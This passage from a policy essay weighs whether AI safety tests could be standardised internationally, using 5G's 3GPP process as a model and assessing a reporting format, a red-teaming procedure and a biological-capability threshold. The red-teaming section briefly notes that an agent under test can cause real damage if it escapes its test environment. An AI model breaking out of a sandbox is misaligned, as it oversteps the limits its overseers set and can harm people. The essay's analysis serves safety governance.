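The declaration's weakness is that the French presidency gave no timetable or penalties. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists it as a diplomatic statement. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration lacks enforcement, and that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. Two developers could therefore both keep the promise to support independent evaluation and still release models after very different results.

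Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting without signing the declaration, and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also attended. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, but supported more exchange between experts. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered AISI's expertise and said he would put AI at the front of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, the two countries missing from both declarations. But its members would have to agree on a text, and the group has no laboratory or standards committee to carry it out.

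### Who has joined what

| Country or organisation | Institutes' network | September declaration, at launch | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU | Yes | Yes, through the president of the Commission | No |
| Australia, Kenya, Singapore | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finland, Netherlands | Through the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Norway, Bahrain | No | Yes | Yes |
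| Britain, Japan, South Korea, United States | Yes | No | No |
| China, India | No | No | No |

Canada is the only country that belongs to the network in its own right and signed both declarations. China and India have not joined the network or signed either declaration, although both take part in SC 42 and the ITU. The United States belongs to the network but did not sign the declarations, which call for common standards backed by political commitments. This pattern suggests that governments find it easier to let their experts compare methods than to promise what they will do with the results.

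Ten companies signed the Paris Call: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer. Google and Meta have joined other safety efforts, including the Frontier Model Forum and the voluntary commitments in Seoul. But if the current Paris signatories agreed on a common test, it would not cover Google's Gemini, one of the main competitors to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, or any model made in China.

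## Whether the method that produced 5G would work for AI safety tests

Three of the seven standards bodies behind 3GPP want to find out whether its method would suit AI. In November 2026 Europe's ETSI, South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA) and Japan's Telecommunication Technology Committee (TTC) announced a letter of intent to study an "AI Partnership Project". TelecomTV's *What's up with… Verizon, Deutsche Telekom, ETSI* quotes ETSI's description of the project as a "global, industry-led partnership".

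### The AI Partnership Project

So far the three bodies have agreed only to talk. According to TeleSemana (2026), a Spanish-language telecoms news site, they signed the letter of intent in Seoul but have not created an organisation, begun technical work or set a deadline for deciding whether to go ahead. Telecompaper's *ETSI to explore 3GPP-inspired AI standards partnership with Japanese, South Korean peers* says the letter provides for "preliminary activities". ETSI's *our partnerships* lists a letter of intent first among its partnership types.

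The project would coordinate standards on interoperability, a human-centred approach to AI, and what TeleSemana calls *seguridad*, which can mean either safety or security. ETSI already has a standard for protecting AI systems from attack. Testing whether an AI system could help an attacker would be new for ETSI and much more contentious. The signatories have not said which technologies, uses or test methods the project would cover, or who would govern it.

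3GPP's American, Chinese and Indian partners did not sign the letter, and neither did ARIB, its other Japanese partner. ISO, IEC, the ITU and the AI laboratories are not signatories either. American and Chinese companies might be able to take part through subsidiaries in Europe or Asia, but a safety test would most need the cooperation of the laboratories in the United States and China.

The signatories have their own reasons for trying. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, for standards to support the EU's AI Act (Cadzow 2025, *Polish presidency AI workshop*, slides for ETSI). A global partnership would give ETSI another way to influence AI rules. TTA planned more than 20 core AI standards for 2026 and lists benchmarks, safety and risk among its priorities. It wants to make South Korea a "Rule-Setter", according to ZDNet Korea's *TTA, 국내 AI 표준 56건 ITU 데이터베이스 등재*. Similar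 ambitions also drove 3GPP, so they don't count against the project.

ETSI and TTA have worked together since 1992. An agreement they renewed in March 2025, which ETSI (2025) calls "one of a kind", lets them adopt each other's documents, so they could publish a common text quickly. Bettina Funk, who chairs ETSI's general assembly, acknowledged that priorities in AI standardisation "are not always the same", and said the partnership could complement existing work.

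In June 2026 the national standards bodies of South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Canada agreed to work together on concepts, test methods and conformity assessment before formal standardisation begins. They plan joint trials in fields such as manufacturing and health care, and want to contribute the resulting drafts to international discussions. The head of South Korea's standards agency said the agreement would bring more voices into a field where competition centres on the United States and China, according to SBS's *정부, AI 국제표준 선점 추진…영국·호주 등 4개국과 맞손*. The ITU has also signed a non-binding letter with the GSMA, but the letter concerns AI in telecommunications and has no funding or timeline yet, according to de Looper (2026) in *GSMA and ITU sign letter of intent on telecom AI*.

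### The argument from 5G

The case for copying the 5G method rests on five reasons why rivals could agree:

1. Each company gained from having one common system.
2. Engineers could measure the requirements, and the ITU fixed them before it judged any candidate.
3. Outsiders could check the evidence.
4. Other bodies dealt with the disputed risks.
5. The technology changed slowly enough for a process that took about eight years.

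If the five conditions that helped produce 5G also held for AI safety tests, rivals would probably agree on those tests too. But the success of 5G alone cannot show that all five conditions were necessary. For example, governments adopted a common UN crash test even though cars do not have to work with each other. If AI lacks one of the conditions, something else may be able to replace it.

### What rivals would gain

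By 2016, a company that rejected the common 5G system had no comparable market to sell to. An AI developer can ignore a common safety test and still sell its model, and it may be better off without the test if it expects a bad result. Roberts and Ziosi heard that developers such as OpenAI had little incentive to learn the procedures of standards bodies because their products work without common standards. A safety test is also unlikely to earn anyone patent royalties.

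Developers would gain more if several governments required tests. Suppose ten governments each demand a different hacking test, and each test has 40 runs of up to 100 million tokens. A developer could use up to 40 billion tokens on the ten tests, but only 4 billion on a shared one. With a shared test, it also wouldn't have to wait for ten reports and explain why they disagree. Phone makers benefit from a common radiation test in the same way, although phones don't need that test to connect to a network. Roberts and Ziosi treat this as a distinct purpose of standards, which is to reduce the costs that one country's rules impose on companies elsewhere.

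The saving exists only if governments require the test and accept each other's results. Even then, a developer with a risky model might prefer ten separate tests, because it could start selling wherever the test was easiest to pass. Governments would therefore have to use laws to create much of the pressure that the market created for 5G. An industry-led body cannot pass such laws, so the AI Partnership Project looks better suited to helping different companies' AI agents work together than to writing safety tests.

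### Setting the requirements in advance

The ITU's members could ask for 20 gigabits per second before any candidate existed because they were describing something they wanted. Developers often don't intend a model's dangerous abilities, so a committee cannot list them all beforehand. Some properties of an AI system may appear only after release, when people use it in new settings. For this reason, Roberts and Ziosi contrast AI with shipping containers, which a manufacturer can build and test from the standard alone. They think an AI standard will need more detailed supporting documents, at least for now.

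The ITU stated that its 5G requirements were not a forecast of performance in actual networks, but evaluators could still use them to judge the candidates. A hacking test would likewise be enough to compare models if a committee fixed the simulated network, harness, token budget and number of runs, and stated that the score applies only under those conditions.

It would also make lobbying harder. Companies that helped set the 5G thresholds had a fair idea of what their own designs could do. An AI developer knows much less about how a model it has not yet trained will score, so it cannot be sure which rules will favour it. This protection is incomplete, because developers can predict how some rules would affect them. For example, a company that publishes its models for anyone to download already knows it could not meet a requirement to withdraw them.

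A badly set threshold could do more harm in AI safety testing than in 5G. If the ITU had asked for twice as many connected devices as anyone needed, companies would have wasted some money. A hacking threshold set at twice the right level could allow the release of a model that criminals then use to shut down hospitals. A committee can't set that threshold without some idea of how much harm follows from a given score, which its members don't yet have.

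### Checking the evidence

An engineer could simulate the performance of a 5G candidate on an ordinary computer system from a written description. Evaluators of an AI model need access to the model itself, because nobody can work out from a description what it will do. For many of the most capable models, the developer decides who gets access and on what terms. For instance, METR needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its account of GPT-5.6 Sol.

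The outside groups that evaluated 5G were not very independent either, but several of them checked the same candidate and could contradict each other. Government AI institutes could do the same if two of them ran the same test on the same model without seeing each other's results, then published both. They have already run joint tests on downloadable models.

For other models, a developer would have to give access to institutes from more than one country. An American laboratory might accept a British institute as well as its own government's, but it would be very unlikely to give a Chinese institute early access to its best model, and Chinese developers have similar reasons to distrust CAISI. Groups from rival countries and companies could check the same 5G technology, whereas most checking of AI would take place among allies, so a good result would be less persuasive to the governments that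 most need convincing.

### When the test is about the disputed risk

3GPP's radio engineers could let bodies such as ICNIRP decide how much radiation is safe and let governments decide whether to trust a Chinese supplier. A committee on AI safety tests cannot avoid the disputed risk so easily, because it is trying to measure that risk.

The radiation test for phones is a better precedent for AI safety tests than the 5G radio. Like them, it measures something people argue about, and engineers agreed on it by leaving the limit on radiation out of the standard. A hacking standard could specify how laboratories measure the rate at which a model takes over a particular network, and each government could decide what rate to tolerate.

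This separation would be harder to maintain for AI. Most regulators accept that radio waves harm people mainly by heating them, so strict and lenient countries can use the same measurement. Governments agree less about what to measure in an AI model. One may worry most about what criminals could do with it, and another about whether it obeys its operators. Some companies may also oppose the measurement itself, as the EU opposed a scientific assessment of zilpaterol at Codex.

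Galmar, the former telecommunications engineer, points to a different problem with leaving risks to others. When he worked on 3G phones, people were already worried about radiation and specialists wrote guidelines to deal with it, but nobody discussed the social risks. He was reading specifications for keeping video smooth as users moved between mobile and indoor networks, and did not foresee that a better experience might make phones more addictive. He now teaches in Taiwan and sees behaviour in his students that he says did not exist 15 years earlier.

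Galmar still admires 3GPP as an example of worldwide agreement. In 2024 he suggested that its regional partners could lead on particular technical standards for AI, which is close to what ETSI, TTA and TTC are now exploring. He thought the main obstacle was widespread concern about the risks of generative AI, and warned that copying 3GPP with so little input from civil society could cause further social problems. He thinks governments, service providers and civil society share responsibility for addiction with the phone industry.

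A few consumer advocates at 3GPP meetings in 2003 probably would not have predicted the effects of smartphones. But Galmar identifies a gap in the argument from 5G. Engineers can leave a risk to another body only if someone has noticed the risk and a body exists to handle it. AI testers have to look for dangers that nobody has noticed yet, so a committee that tests only for risks its members already agree on will miss some of the most important ones.

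### Keeping up with the models

A process like the ITU's would take too long for AI, where models can go from failing most of a benchmark to passing most of it within eight months. Roberts and Ziosi already consider the consensus process too slow for detailed tests of the newest models, and they expect new abilities and AI agents to strain it further.

However, the eight-year comparison somewhat understates how fast the 5G method can work. 3GPP finished its first 5G specification 13 months after its members settled the dispute over error-correcting codes. It then added features in numbered releases, while the ITU's main requirements stayed the same. SC 42 could likewise set the lasting rules for AI tests, while a faster organisation maintained the tasks and issued them in numbered releases. A certificate could then state that a model had passed "release 4" of a hacking test, and a regulator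 would know whether that release was out of date.

3GPP's pace would still be too slow, because its full Releases 15 and 16 came about two years apart and an AI test might need replacing every few months. Hundreds of companies cannot negotiate every new task that quickly. A small expert team could, but everyone else would have to trust choices they did not help make. That is probably unavoidable for tests of the newest models, so the rules for appointing and supervising the team are important enough to settle by consensus.

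### What Roberts and Ziosi want formal bodies to do

Roberts and Ziosi consider three possible futures for ISO, IEC and the ITU. One is that newer organisations replace them, as happened when ISO tried to write internet standards but lost out to groups such as the Internet Engineering Task Force. They reject this for AI because companies needed internet standards to connect their networks, whereas they have weaker reasons to write strong AI safety standards without outside pressure. ISO and IEC already work with regulators and certification firms, which can apply some of that pressure.

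The formal bodies could instead use their faster procedures, such as publicly available specifications, more often, but Roberts and Ziosi fear that this would weaken the careful consensus-building that gives these bodies their reputation.

Roberts and Ziosi therefore recommend that ISO and IEC write general rules and management standards for well-established problems, while consortia and government institutes write the detailed tests for new ones. The consortia MLCommons and the Partnership on AI already have liaisons with the ISO/IEC AI committees. Roberts and Ziosi found that links with the government institutes appeared weak, although these institutes employ many of the people who know how to test advanced models.

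This advice is sensible and resembles what happened in 5G, where the ITU set general requirements and 3GPP worked out the details. But it may be too cautious about test methods, because Roberts and Ziosi studied fairness, which is unusually hard to standardise. Countries define fairness differently in law. In American practice, a selection rate for one group that is less than 80% of the most favoured group's is a possible sign of discrimination. One interviewee said that using a standard based on this rule would be illegal in Britain. Formal bodies could probably agree on more of the method for a hacking test, because whether a model took over a simulated network is a more factual question.

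As with Appia's specifications, the division of labour would give a lot of power to whoever writes the details. ISO and IEC would need a way to stop recognising a partner's test when outside experts find serious faults in it.

### Three possible standards

How far consensus can go depends on what the standard contains. A format for reporting test results requires much less of the parties than a procedure for red teaming, and a limit on biological capability requires the most. The estimates in the last row of this table are rough judgements.

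| | Reporting format | Red-teaming procedure | Biological threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain for developers | One report can serve several governments | Fewer repeated tests, if governments accept the results | Little for a developer near the limit |
| Measurement | Easy to check whether a report is complete | Can fix hours and tools, but hardly skill | No agreed link between a score and harm |
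| Outside checks | Need the test records | Need the model | Need the model and specialists who can keep secrets |
| Disputed risk | Can leave it to governments | Can leave most of it to governments | Must settle it |
| Useful life | Probably several years | Attack methods need frequent updates | Unknown |
| Agreement at ISO/IEC or the ITU by 2030 | Likely | Likely for chatbots, doubtful for agents | Very unlikely |

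#### A reporting format

Under a reporting standard, testers would record the choices behind a result, such as the harness and the number of runs. Nobody would have to accept a limit or change how they test. OpenAI, Canada's industry ministry and the government institutes already recommend broadly similar records, and SC 42's draft on testing generative AI will also cover documentation.

Members would probably argue about how much to disclose, since a developer may not want competitors to see its harness. The Canadian ministry's suggestion that the public get less detail than governments do would resolve most of that disagreement. The ISO/IEC rule that requirements must be verifiable would help keep the wording specific, since an auditor can check whether testers allowed 40 runs of 100 million tokens each, but not whether they made "reasonable efforts".

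Getting companies to use the format may be harder than getting committees to agree on it. A developer with embarrassing results could ignore it or publish nothing unless a law or a large customer required reports in that format. A reporting standard would still be useful, because a government that later decides to require tests could refer to it immediately.

#### A red-teaming procedure

SC 42 has made progress on red teaming, which its draft on generative AI covers. The draft is a technical specification, which is easier to approve than a full standard. Members should be able to agree on how to plan an exercise, record successful attacks and protect testers who have to read disturbing material. Companies already do much of this, and a common procedure would make their reports easier to compare.

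They will find it harder to decide how much effort is enough. Suppose a chatbot has a flaw that a tester has a 0.5% chance of finding each hour. A team that works for 200 hours has about a 63% chance of finding it, whereas a team that works for 2,000 hours is almost certain to. If a standard requires 200 hours, more than a third of teams that do only the minimum will miss the flaw. Small companies will want a low minimum because they cannot afford more, and a government worried about determined attackers will want a high one. In this case, choosing the method partly means deciding how much risk is acceptable.

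A committee could avoid the problem by offering several levels of effort and requiring the report to state which one the testers used. Governments could then demand a higher level for riskier products. This would probably work for chatbots, which testers can attack by typing. Agents are harder to test because testers have to build whole environments for them, and an exercise can cause real damage if the agent gets out of its test environment. The government institutes have not yet agreed on guidance on how to red team agents, and SC 42 is unlikely to agree on a strict procedure before they do.

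#### A threshold for dangerous biological capability

A biological threshold would require members to agree on facts, values and interests at the same time. Suppose 20% of people without scientific training can complete a laboratory procedure with an internet search, and 30% can with a model's help. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need to test nearly 300 people in each group, and the developer might replace the model before they finished.

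Even a perfect trial would not settle the main dispute. One government might find the extra 10 percentage points intolerable because a single success could start an epidemic. Another might reply that the procedure is only one of many steps in making a weapon, that very few people would try, and that the same model helps thousands of scientists develop medicines. Nobody has enough data on real attacks to show which government is right, and the two might still disagree even with that data.

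The best reason for optimism is that no government wants an epidemic, whoever starts it. OpenAI has called for shared "safety bars", and governments have agreed on a figure for plutonium. But plutonium's properties don't change, whereas a threshold for a model would depend on a test that has to be secret, that few people are qualified to judge, and that new models may soon make obsolete.

The voting rules add to the difficulty, since just over a quarter of the votes could block a full ISO/IEC standard and a single government might be able to block an ITU text. A committee that badly needed agreement could also settle on a limit so high that no existing model would reach it. That might be worse than no limit, because developers could present a meaningless certificate as official proof of safety.

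A small group of governments with similar values would have a better chance, especially if they negotiated in private and revised the number often. Fort thought such a group was best suited to setting thresholds. ISO and IEC could contribute a public standard for writing and protecting secret biology questions, and countries outside the group could use that standard too.
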